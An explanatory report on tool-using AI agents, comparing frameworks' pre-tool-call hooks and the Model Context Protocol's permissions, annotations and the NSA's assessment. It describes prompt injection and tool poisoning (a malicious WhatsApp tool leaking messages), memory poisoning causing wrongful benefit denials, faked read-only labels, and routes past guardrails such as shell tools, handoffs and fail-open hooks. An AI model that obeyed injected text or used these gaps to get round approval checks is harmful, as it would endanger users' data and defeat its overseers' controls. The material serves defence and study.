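# Agent frameworks and portable safety controls for tool-using AI

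## How agents call tools and what a portable control must do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a web search or a script that sends mail. The model produces only text, and the agent framework, which some writers call a harness, turns some of that text into action. The framework builds the model's input, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Well-known frameworks include LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. A large organisation can easily end up running several because its teams chose at different times for different jobs.

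The differences between agent frameworks make agents harder to control and may be dangerous. Security teams want to write a rule once and have it work everywhere. A portable control is a rule on permissions, monitoring or logging that has the same effect in several frameworks, but it is an open question how far the differences between frameworks allow such controls. Much of the industry has settled on one open standard for connecting agents to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This gives overseers a common place to look, but it may also give attackers a common target.

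### The path of one tool call

Suppose a customer asks a company to erase her account, and the company's support agent has a tool for that. The model first needs information about the tool in its input. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, the AI application requests a list of tools. For each tool, it receives a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The framework copies this material into the model's input alongside the user's request.

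The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as the deletion function on customer 4471. This call is still only text. The framework parses it, recognises a tool call and sends it to the program that offers the tool. The program runs the function, which deletes the record, and returns a result. The framework adds the result to the model's input, and the model either makes another call or answers the customer.

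*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Model Context Protocol (MCP) security, describes the application's role in tool calls as a buffer between a probabilistic model and a deterministic protocol. This buffer stops malformed requests, but a well-formed request to delete the wrong customer goes through unless someone has added a check. The check belongs between the model's request and the program's run, before a mistake can do harm. A later check can only report what has happened. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call at this point, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but developers can leave both out.

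When a tool call fails for a reason the model might correct, such as a date in the wrong format, the specification recommends that the application pass the error text to the model so that it can try again. This is useful, but after a failed deletion the model may make a second attempt with other arguments or through another tool. A log of only successful calls would omit the failed attempts.

In the July 2026 version of the specification, a program can also respond to a call by asking for more input, and the application then repeats the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed the change because it lets Supabase's tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026).

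This loop has a built-in weakness because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results all reach the model as text in one input. Prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. It could appear in an email in the support queue, a web page or the output of an earlier tool call. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's own description, which the model receives even if it never calls the tool. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration with the messaging service WhatsApp. Researchers connected an application to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious one, and the malicious tool's description was enough to make the application expose the user's messages without notice or approval. The description had been harmless at installation and changed later,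 so approval at installation gives little protection unless a changed description cancels it.

The same weakness makes the simplest control, an instruction to the model, unreliable. A company can write "never delete a record without approval" into the model's instructions, and a good model will usually comply, but other text in the input can override that sentence. Software outside the model must enforce any rule that has to hold against prompt injection.

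### From custom connectors to a common protocol

Early frameworks each had their own way of describing tools, passing arguments, storing credentials and reporting errors, so a Slack connector built for one framework did not work with another. Gaire and colleagues trace three phases: hand-written code for each pairing, then plugin systems such as OpenAI's, which standardised tool descriptions but tied developers to one vendor's models, and finally an open standard.

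Without a common protocol, every framework needs a separate connector for every tool, which engineers call the M×N problem. For example, 5 frameworks and 20 tools need 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With a common protocol, each framework and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. Adding a sixth framework would then take one more implementation instead of 20 more connectors.

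Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) attributes the release to the custom work that every new data source required. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers designed the protocol. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), Soria Parra had the idea because he was frustrated at constantly copying code between Claude's desktop application and his programming editor, and the two modeled MCP on the Language Server Protocol. That earlier standard connected code editors to programming languages in roughly the way MCP was meant to connect AI applications to tools.

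Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a company's own agent. It contains clients, each of which uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the same machine or on the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, while a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

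In this design, the host is responsible for security policy and user consent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages and the authorization rules for access to servers, but it cannot check that a host asks the user before sending a call. The NSA guidance quotes MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." MCP's documentation also limits the protocol's scope to the exchange of context and leaves open how an application uses its model.

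The saving in connectors does not automatically extend to controls. Although 25 implementations replace 100 connectors, the checks are still in five differently built hosts, so an organisation with ten rules may have to write fifty pieces of policy and keep them consistent. Even the figure of 25 is a best case, because it depends on all the implementations behaving alike. The NSA found that they vary widely in how they interpret and respond to messages.

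None of this has slowed adoption. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The fund's top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), so the protocol now belongs to a body that includes direct competitors. At the time, MCP had 10,000 active servers, and its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers, had more than 97 million downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2025).

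On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol Blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads across the main kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The two figures are consistent if the true number was between 400 and 500 million. In November, Faisal (2026) reported a newer figure from Anthropic in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*. Download counts show the direction of adoption but are a rough measure of its size, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. They also don't show how many agents or organisations use the protocol.

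MCP covers the link between an agent and its tools, but agents can also act in other ways. Agent-to-agent protocols, such as Google's A2A, let one agent hand a task to another and follow its progress without access to the other's internal workings. Agents also use command lines and functions built into their framework, neither of which goes through MCP. LLM Agents Survey's *Agent Infrastructure & Protocols* describes smolagents, a Hugging Face library whose agents write and execute Python code instead of making structured tool calls. A control that covers only MCP traffic will not detect an agent that deletes a customer record using a command line and the right password.

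### Three tests for a portable control

The controls discussed here are permissions, monitoring and logging. Permissions determine which agent may make a call, on whose behalf and with which arguments, and are checked before the call runs. In monitoring, software or people watch calls as they happen so they can raise an alarm or halt the agent. Logging keeps a record of calls that people can read afterwards.

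The running example is a rule that an agent may delete a customer record only after a named person has approved the deletion, and that the system must record every attempt.

This demand is harder to meet in software than most managers would expect. To show that a "named person" approved a call, the system has to know who clicked the button. The NSA notes that many MCP implementations ask the user to press "yes" or "allow", while some offer no way to codify such approvals. "Every attempt" includes calls that a person refused, calls that failed and calls that the agent repeated. Before any of this, something has to recognise that a given call is a deletion.

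The rule is portable across a set of frameworks if it passes three tests in each of them:

1. The organisation can state the same rule.
2. The rule takes effect at an equivalent point in the path of the call.
3. The rule leaves a comparable record.

The rule is easy to state when the agent has a dedicated deletion tool, because a permission can refer to the tool by name. It is harder to state for a general-purpose tool, such as the one in a Model Context Protocol specification example that runs any database query the model supplies. A framework whose permissions work on tool names can allow or forbid that tool, but it cannot single out the queries that delete customers. For that, the rule must be able to refer to the tool's arguments. Tool annotations, which a server can use to mark a tool as read-only, for example, offer only limited help, because the specification requires clients to treat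 them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

For the deletion rule, an equivalent point is any point after the arguments are final and before the program runs. Two frameworks can both advertise approvals or safety checks but run them at different times. LLM Agents Survey describes LangGraph as a framework in which developers lay out a workflow as an explicit graph, with checkpoints where a human can step in. It describes the guardrails of OpenAI's Agents SDK as validation checks that run in parallel with the agent. A parallel check may catch a bad answer before the customer sees it but finish too late to stop a deletion. An approval can also come too early. If a user approves a server once, when connecting to it, there is not yet a particular deletion to approve, and the NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without a new request for consent.

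An auditor who wants to know how many customer records the company's agents tried to delete last month needs the same facts from every framework: which agent acted, which tool and arguments it used, who approved or refused the call, and what happened. Inconsistent tool names can make these records hard to compare. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers may offer tools with the same name, and the servers themselves may share a name. Applications that combine several servers should therefore distinguish the tools, for instance by adding a prefix, but each developer chooses the scheme. As a result, one deletion tool can appear under different names in two frameworks' logs, or different tools can share a name, and the auditor has to resolve this before counting the attempted deletions.

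A framework can pass one of these tests and fail another, so identical wording in two configuration files is weak evidence that the frameworks behave the same way. Both files may require approval for deletions, but one framework may request it before the call while the other only flags the deletion afterwards. Or both may request approval before the call, but only one may record who responded.

### Where a control can sit

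An organisation can put a control in the framework itself, at a gateway, or in the operating system and network.

Inside the framework, the control attaches to a hook, a point where the framework lets outside code inspect, change or block a step. There it has access to the conversation and the user. But hooks differ between frameworks, so a common control needs an adapter for each one. An adapter is code that translates between the control and that framework's own hooks or records.

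A gateway is a separate service that can check and record tool calls on their way to the server. One gateway can serve many frameworks, provided their calls go through it. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, HTTP requests in MCP's July 2026 version carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message body. With the general database tool, the gateway still has to read the body, because the header contains the tool's name but the deletion is in the query.

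Operating-system and network limits apply to whatever the agent or a server does on a machine, including on the command line, but they cover only files, processes and connections, not customers or approvals. LLM Agents Survey describes one access-control system of this kind, AgentBound. Its policies, modelled on Android's app permissions, list the file locations, network hosts and system calls an MCP server may use, and the server's code needs no changes. Such a policy could block a server from the customer database altogether, but it could not distinguish a deletion that a manager approved from one that nobody did. For the example rule, these limits are best used to cut the agent's command line off from the database, so that the only remaining route is through a framework or gateway that can pause a deletion and request approval.

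## What audits of agent frameworks find

To enforce the deletion rule, an agent framework needs a hook that runs before the tool and can stop it. All six frameworks compared below have one, under names such as wrapper, guardrail, callback and middleware, but it does nothing until a developer adds a check. The frameworks differ in which calls the hook covers and in what happens when the check itself fails. These differences determine whether one rule can have the same effect in all six.

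### Six hooks compared

The table is based on the developers' own documentation. The sources are LangChain's reference manual for LangGraph and Anthropic's guide to hooks for the Claude Agent SDK, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The other entries come from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, CrewAI's guide to execution hooks, Microsoft's *Agent Middleware*, and Google's *Types of Callbacks* and *Plugins* for its Agent Development Kit (ADK).

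| Framework | Hook before the tool call | How it blocks | Calls it covers | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Tool-call wrapper | Returns without executing the tool | Tool calls of the agent that has the wrapper, or only selected tools | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool input guardrail | Rejects the call or halts the run | Function tools that carry the guardrail; not hosted tools or the built-in computer, shell and patch tools | No |
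| Claude Agent SDK | PreToolUse hook | Returns "deny" | Built-in and MCP tools, filtered by name | No, though a separate permission flow is |
| Google ADK | Before-tool callback | Returns a substitute result, so the tool never runs | One agent's tools or, through a plugin, every tool under one runner | No |
| CrewAI | Pre-tool-call hook | Raises a dedicated "abort" error | All crews, one crew, or selected agents and tools | No |
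| Microsoft Agent Framework | Function middleware | Ends the chain before the function runs | Function calls; in .NET, only for agents built on one type of chat client | No |

The LangGraph wrapper receives the tool call and a function, called the handler, that executes the tool. According to a LangChain guide reposted by Remote OpenClaw, the developer's code can call the handler to proceed or return early to stop. The wrapper can also execute the tool several times for one request, with different arguments each time. If a deletion tool ran three times this way, a log of the model's requests would show only one call, so the code inside the wrapper has to record each attempt.

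OpenAI's hook has the narrowest coverage of the six. A guardrail on the company's deletion function checks every call to that function, but not deletions made through the built-in shell tool. A later version of OpenAI's page adds that handoffs, in which one agent passes control to another, also bypass tool guardrails.

The SDK's better-known input guardrails are a poor substitute for validating tool calls. They check only the user's request to the first agent in a chain, and by default they run in parallel with the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

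Anthropic's hook runs on shell commands only if the developer's name filter includes the shell tool. In Anthropic's example, a hook stops the agent from changing a file of secrets with its writing and editing tools, but doesn't run if the agent writes the same file from the command line. The filter matches only tool names, so the developer has to check the arguments in the hook's code.

Google offers the same hook at two levels. A callback belongs to one agent, so each team must remember to add it. Developers register a plugin once, and it applies to every agent and tool under the same runner, the component that executes the agents. Google recommends plugins for security rules. CrewAI's global hooks apply similarly widely within one running process.

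### When the check fails or has no objection

In CrewAI, only the dedicated abort error stops a call. The framework ignores any other error so that one faulty hook cannot crash a run. If the deletion check has to consult an approvals service and the service is down, the deletion therefore goes ahead. CrewAI warns developers about this behavior, called failing open, in the same guide.

If a check crashes in the Claude Agent SDK, the call goes on to the normal permission flow, which may or may not block it. Recent versions let the developer choose to block the call instead. If a check hangs, the SDK blocks the call after a time limit, which is ten minutes by default. In Google's ADK, plugins raise the error to the surrounding application, which should end the run before the tool executes. The same bug in a check could therefore let a deletion through in CrewAI but stop it in ADK.

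Even the return value a check uses when it finds no problem has to change between frameworks. In the Claude Agent SDK, the check returns an empty object, and returning nothing counts as a failure. In the Python version of Google's ADK, returning nothing lets the tool run, while an empty object cancels the call and becomes its result. A developer who copied the check from Anthropic's SDK to ADK without changing that value would block every call the check was meant to allow.

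Agent frameworks show signs of converging. The software kits from GitHub and Snowflake use the same field name as Anthropic's for the decision to allow or deny a call. An adapter therefore doesn't have to translate that name, but it still has to account for how each kit behaves. In GitHub's kit, for example, a hook that returns nothing allows the tool call.

A tool call's arguments can also change after a check has read them. ADK runs plugins before an agent's own callbacks, which may change the arguments, so a company-wide plugin could approve the deletion of customer 4471 and a team's callback could then alter the number. In the Claude Agent SDK, matching hooks run in parallel and any of them may replace the input, so Anthropic advises developers not to write a hook that depends on another having run first. Only the organisation's own code can cause this problem, so it is more a risk of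 error than of attack.

Several frameworks can pause for human approval. OpenAI's SDK pauses the run at a tool marked as needing approval, and the application can store the paused run and resume it later. LangChain's approval settings let the reviewer approve, edit or reject the call. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* shows how to require approval for individual tools. The reviewer's reply is only true or false, so the application has to record the reviewer's name separately.

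CrewAI is better at recording attempted tool calls. According to its guide to tool hooks, the hooks that run after a tool call still run when an earlier hook has blocked the call, so a monitoring hook receives blocked deletions as well as completed ones.

### The Containment Gap audit

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and AutoGPT, an open-source framework designed for highly autonomous agents. The audit examined what each framework provides by default, rather than what developers could build with it according to its documentation.

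Their starting point is a model of one turn of the agent's loop:

Φ(o, m) = E(B(P(o), m))

Here P processes the outside input o, B reasons over the result and the stored memory m, and E executes the action. Another function then writes the outcome back to memory. If E runs whatever B produces, nothing outside the model limits what the agent does. Hossain and colleagues propose placing a policy gate, π, between B and E, so that only actions in a permitted set can run. They call this condition containment and derive six principles from it.

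Two raters scored each framework on each principle, 18 judgements in all, using official documentation, source code and published security studies. They rated each safeguard as on by default, available with explicit configuration, or absent. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled their disagreements in discussion with a third rater.

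| Principle | What it requires | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-execution separation | A policy gate between the model's plan and the tool | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
| Capability scoping | Limits for each session on tools, arguments, call rate and duration | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
| Memory integrity | A check on everything written to long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
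| Layer-transition validation | Security checks at every internal boundary as well as at the input | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Configurable |
| Runtime monitoring | Detection of anomalies during a run, with containment in response | Configurable | Configurable | Configurable |

No framework met any principle by default. With configuration, LangChain could meet four, AutoGPT one and the OpenAI Agents SDK five.

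Those totals are generous, because the raters gave credit for partial mechanisms. OpenAI's SDK is rated "configurable" for authenticated communication, although the raters' own note records no cryptographic verification. LangChain gets the same rating for runtime monitoring because of its tracing product, which records runs but does not detect anomalies. The OpenAI SDK's "absent" rating on memory integrity may be too harsh, since it reflects the lack of a built-in memory layer rather than a failure to protect one. The high kappa measures how consistently two people applied the scoring, so it isn't evidence that five configurable principles make an agent safer than four.

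Hossain and colleagues also find that the most autonomous framework has the fewest safeguards, which they attribute to a design trade-off. They may be right, but three frameworks are too few to establish a correlation.

The audit was published in June 2026 but cites framework documentation consulted in 2025, and these products change monthly. Most of the documentation behind the hook comparison is newer, and it supports the audit's central point. LangChain and OpenAI both now describe hooks that can block a tool call, but developers still have to add them.

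### Testing a gate and a memory check

Hossain and colleagues built a simulated welfare office in LangChain to test whether the missing safeguards matter. Its agent approved or denied invented benefit claims under a fixed rule on income and household size. The researchers then added two safeguards, a gate on tool calls and a check on memory, both written as deterministic code that uses no language model.

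The gate first blocks any call that exceeds the agent's rate limit, then any call to a tool that isn't on an approved list. For tools that read or write files, it then works out which file the request actually refers to and blocks the call if that file is outside the permitted locations. It allows all other calls.

The researchers tried 100 disallowed tool calls: 50 reads outside the permitted directory, 25 calls to unauthorised external services and 25 writes to protected files. All 100 went through without the gate, and none did with it. The gate added an average of 0.129 milliseconds per call, which is negligible because a model usually takes seconds to respond.

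The perfect score largely follows from the gate's design, since a gate that refuses every unlisted tool will stop every call to one. The experiment shows that the gate is in the right place and that calls pass through it. It did not measure how often a gate with a realistic policy would block legitimate work. The gate also would not stop a well-formed request to delete the wrong customer, because the deletion tool would be on the approved list. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that neither safeguard handles a series of calls that are harmless individually but harmful together.

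A single false entry in the agent's memory caused it to wrongly deny every later eligible claim from the targeted region, and average accuracy on all claims fell from 91% to 56%. With the memory check in place, the false entry caused no wrongful denials, and average accuracy rose to 97%.

A second version of the task used a more complicated eligibility rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 92.5%, while the rate of wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from zero to 75%. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90% and the rate of wrongful denials in the region rose from 25% to 87.5%. Because overall accuracy changed so little, an organisation that wants to catch this kind of harm has to monitor results separately for each group the decisions affect.

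The memory check did less well here. It removed the effect entirely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-4o-mini about one in six targeted decisions stayed wrong. This matters for the paper's theorem that a policy gate and validated memory writes together prevent any single-step memory attack from causing a lasting violation, because the proof assumes that the check rejects every malicious write. The theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption, and the hard part is building a check that satisfies it. The check in the experiment looks for fixed text patterns, and Hossain and colleagues describe it as fragile against changes in wording.

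The samples are also small. For the two commercial models tested on the simple rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, the false entry reduced accuracy from 100% to 87.5% over 40 claims, a difference of five claims. The direction of the effect is convincing because it was the same for every model, but the exact percentages would probably differ in a real benefits office, with messier cases and human reviewers.

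### Portable across models, untested across frameworks

The researchers ran the gate with three models, Qwen-2.5 3B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, and it blocked every disallowed call. They tested the memory check with those three and two more. The study shows that a company can change the model behind its agent and keep the same gate. This is useful but expected, since the gate receives a tool name and some arguments, whichever model produced them. Every run used LangChain, so the study doesn't show whether the safeguards work with other frameworks.

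Changing the framework changes what the gate receives and when. Hossain and colleagues wrapped their safeguards around LangChain's own components and left testing on AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK to future work.

The documentation suggests that the gate's logic should be easy to port, because a tool name and its arguments are available at all six hooks, but that its coverage probably would not carry over. The gate checks file locations only for two tools, one that reads files and one that writes them. In the OpenAI SDK, an agent could change files with the built-in patch tool, which never reaches a tool guardrail. In the Claude Agent SDK, the gate would need the names of that framework's own file tools and a separate rule for the command line. In CrewAI, a crash inside the gate would let the call through unless the developer caught the error and turned it into an abort. A test of 100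 disallowed calls in each framework, including some that use its built-in tools, would show how well the gate works there.

### Different frameworks or optional safeguards

The audit found no principle met by default, more because safeguards are optional than because the frameworks differ. If all six frameworks adopted an identical hook but shipped it with no policy in it, an audit of defaults would come out just as badly. The results would improve if each framework instead shipped its own hook with a working policy, although a security team would still need six adapters.

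Memory and AutoGPT are exceptions because someone has to build the safeguards first. The audit found no memory check to switch on in any of the three frameworks, and the raters found no policy layer to configure in AutoGPT.

Framework developers have a reason to leave the hooks empty, since they cannot know in advance that an application needs a manager's approval to delete a customer but not to look one up. Any default has to be crude, such as refusing every tool that the application developer has not declared, or asking a person about every call. Hossain and colleagues favour refusal, with a list of permitted tools for each session. Chaganti explains in *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* that Microsoft's framework instead runs a tool automatically unless the developer marks it as needing approval. Microsoft's sample code leaves approval off for brevity,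 and Microsoft says in the comments that developers should require it in production. Those comments offer little protection because developers copy sample code.

The Claude Agent SDK, which the audit did not cover, is a partial counterexample. Its hooks are also empty by default, but the agent may ask for permission before it uses certain tools. Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* lists four ways to control tools: hooks, general permission modes, lists of what to allow and deny, and a function that decides cases the other rules leave open. A framework can evidently ship with some protection and remain usable. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer, but OpenAI tells developers that applications built on its Agents SDK do not inherit it and should have their own.

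An audit of defaults also doesn't show how companies run their agents in practice. A bank may have configured every safeguard that LangChain offers, and a start-up may have switched off the prompts in Anthropic's SDK. Testing whether the choice of framework alone changes how often attacks succeed requires separate experiments that hold the model fixed.

The differences between frameworks matter once an organisation decides to make the optional check compulsory. Arcjet, a security company that sells a competing product, notes that developers write and change OpenAI's guardrails in the agent's code, whereas its own product lets a security team set the policy centrally. But Arcjet says its product doesn't cover hosted tools or handoffs in OpenAI's SDK either. Toolkits that connect one policy to several frameworks depend on the same hooks, and an outside product can't check a call that the framework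 doesn't expose to it.

The amount of work also differs. For twenty separately built agents with five function tools each, developers using OpenAI's SDK have to remember to add the guardrail to a hundred tools. In ADK, if each agent has its own application, they have to register the plugin twenty times, and a shared application template could do this for them.

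## What the Model Context Protocol settles about permissions

Hooks differ widely between frameworks, and an organisation can put only some of its permissions into MCP, the protocol the frameworks share. MCP specifies how a client obtains and presents a token for a server, and it gives servers four labels to describe a tool's risk. Developers decide whether a server requires authorization, when the host asks a person for approval, and what effect the labels have. MCP can keep an agent without the right token from using the deletion tool, but developers still have to write the code that gets a named person's approval for a particular deletion.

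### Consent is only a recommendation

A host can conform to the Model Context Protocol specification without ever asking anyone to approve a tool call. The specification's overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page makes the word binding only in capitals. The capitalised wording on consent only recommends it.

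As noted in the overview, MCP cannot enforce consent at the protocol level. A tool call carries the tool's name and arguments, the protocol version and some details of the client's software, but no required field records whether a person approved the call. The server therefore receives the same message whether a manager studied the request or nobody saw it.

Even a server that requests confirmation itself depends on the host to ask the user. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the beta version of the TypeScript development kit, the client passes the server's request to a function written by the application's developer. That function should show the user a form, but it could instead answer yes every time, and nothing in the message would reveal this to the server.

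### What an access token controls

MCP's binding rules mostly cover access to servers. They build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Developers who support it over HTTP should follow MCP's OAuth rules. Servers that run as local programs and exchange messages with the host through standard input and output (stdio) should instead take their credentials from the environment, for example from a key in the machine's settings.

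Suppose the company's customer database has an MCP server that requires authorization. The agent's first request has no token, so the server rejects it and points the client to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. After the user logs in and approves access, the client receives a code, exchanges it for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

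Each token is valid for one MCP server. The client must name that server when it requests the token. The server must reject tokens meant for anyone else and must not pass them on. If the agent also uses a malicious weather server, that server can't use the token it receives to access the customer database, provided the database server checks which server the token was meant for.

Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or writing files. If an agent has a token for reading customer records and tries to delete a record, the server should refuse and list the scopes required for deletion. The client can then go through authorization again to get them. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. If the server does this, an agent with a read-only token never receives a description of the deletion tool.

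Scopes are the closest thing in MCP to a portable control. The server enforces them, so they work the same way whether the agent runs on CrewAI or LangGraph. They can also restrict the general-purpose database tool, because a server may determine the required scopes from a call's arguments and could require a deletion scope for any query that deletes customer records.

But a scope covers a kind of action, while the deletion rule concerns one customer and one approval. Scopes also accumulate, because a client that asks for an additional scope should request its earlier ones again to avoid losing them. An agent given permission for one deletion may therefore hold a token that allows further deletions until the token expires.

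### Four labels for risky tools

MCP's other contribution to permissions is the tool annotation. Model Context Protocol's 2026 post on annotations describes four that relate to risk. Each is true or false and has a default that applies when a tool's developer omits it.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
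| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | True | Warn the user before the call |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client that trusts the server could run read-only tools without asking, ask before running destructive ones, and apply its own policy to tools that only add things. The company's customer lookup would run immediately, and its deletion tool would bring up a dialog. A tool with no labels counts as destructive, so the client would ask before running it too.

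The protocol's labels apply to a whole tool and don't change from call to call, so they work poorly for a general database tool. Its developer has to mark it as destructive because some queries delete data. The client then either asks the user to confirm every query, including harmless lookups, or stops asking and lets deletions through as well.

All four labels default to the worst case, so a client that trusts any other value will be less careful. Those other values are therefore the ones a malicious server has most reason to fake. For example, it can mark a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes the user's files.

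When developers reviewed the original proposal for tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two designers, said they would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with an annotation known to be unreliable. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title. The compromise was to call the annotations hints and let each client decide which servers to trust.

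Most clients trust every installed server equally. That is reasonable for a server that a company wrote and runs behind its own login, but much less so for one that an employee found on the internet. Many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The post describes GitHub's read-only mode as the closest thing in production to filtering tools by label, and about 17% of users turn it on.

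### Proposals for more labels

The post lists five open proposals to extend the annotations. GitHub and OpenAI wrote a joint proposal on trust and data sensitivity after finding gaps while running MCP in production. Another would add a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add one hint, about unsafe output, secrets and trust respectively.

Much of the interest in richer labels comes from the danger of combining tools, which the current labels barely describe. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A tool that searches email may be safe on its own but dangerous in a session that also includes a web browser. With richer labels, a client could detect that an agent had read untrusted content and from then on require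 approval for anything that might send data out.

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because it was unclear how the new labels would change a client's behavior. The post uses this objection as a test for all the proposals, along with whether a label would be useful from an untrusted server and whether it is a hint or a contract. If safety depends on the label being true, the guarantee belongs in authorization, network controls or a sandbox. This seems right, and it limits what any new label can do for the deletion rule, because a false label can prevent the approval that an accurate one could trigger.

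Users also disagree. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large organisations want more labels than MCP has.

In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project chartered an interest group to work through the proposals. One question in its charter is whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which could solve the problem with the database tool. The group can only make recommendations, and changes to the specification go through a separate process. The July 2026 specification added none of the proposed risk labels.

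### The NSA's assessment

The NSA published its information sheet in May 2026, when the November 2025 version of MCP was current. The agency found that the protocol had spread faster than its security model had developed.

The NSA objected that the protocol did not tie a session to an identity. Many implementations had no authentication, and those with it often failed to distinguish permission to read data from permission to create, update or delete it. Clients and servers also could not exchange information about a user's role when they connected. The sheet's clearest example is GitHub's MCP server, which received blanket access to act for the user. A malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one.

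The NSA warns that approved servers can gain new capabilities without fresh consent. This can happen with honest suppliers too, since a supplier may gradually improve a server until it has access to something sensitive that nobody reviewed.

The NSA complained that the core specification set no requirements for how tokens expire, how clients renew them or how an organisation revokes them. A stolen token or session might then let an attacker impersonate a legitimate client. The NSA also noted that MCP does not ensure idempotency, so a tool may act twice if the same message arrives twice.

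The variation the NSA found between implementations also matters for permissions, because one component may rely on a safeguard that another doesn't provide. The sheet's example is less convincing. Two AI travel agents receive the same request, and one connects it to an earlier email while the other treats it as new. This difference comes from the models and their stored context, so a stricter protocol would not remove it.

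The sheet collects known weaknesses and demonstrations but does not measure how common they are. It is good evidence that a system can conform to MCP and still be unsafe, but weaker evidence about how safe typical systems are. Scans of live servers are more useful for that.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Two months later, MCP's maintainers released the protocol's largest revision since launch, which removes sessions. Previously, a client opened a connection with a handshake and, over HTTP, could receive a session identifier to send with every later request. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client details, and any copy of the server can handle it.

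This makes it easier to authorise individual calls. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, there was no clean way with sessions to decide whether a particular agent could make a particular call on behalf of a particular user. A company's platform team first had to reconstruct the session's context. Now the token arrives with the request. A policy should rely on the token, because the client details in the request are self-reported.

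The revision also puts the method and tool name in HTTP headers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must reject any request whose headers don't match its body. A gateway that bases decisions on the headers therefore depends on the server behind it to check that they are accurate.

A server can have clients copy selected arguments into headers as well. In the specification's example, a database tool puts the database's region in a header but leaves the query in the body. The company could give its database tool an argument for the type of operation, and its gateway could then block every call marked as a deletion. The server would have to check that the query matched the marked type. Personal data should stay out of the headers because every intermediary on the route can read them.

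Two of the changes to authorization deal with clients that use many servers. Each server may have a different authorization server, and in a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a login code that another one issued. Clients must now record which authorization server they expect a response from and compare it with the issuer named in the response before using the code. The protection is incomplete because the protocol only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the response. If the name is missing and the authorization server has not advertised that it would include it, the client proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

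The other change concerns the credentials a client uses to identify itself. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to store these separately for each issuer and forbids reusing one issuer's credentials with another. When an MCP server moves to a new authorization server, its clients have to register again.

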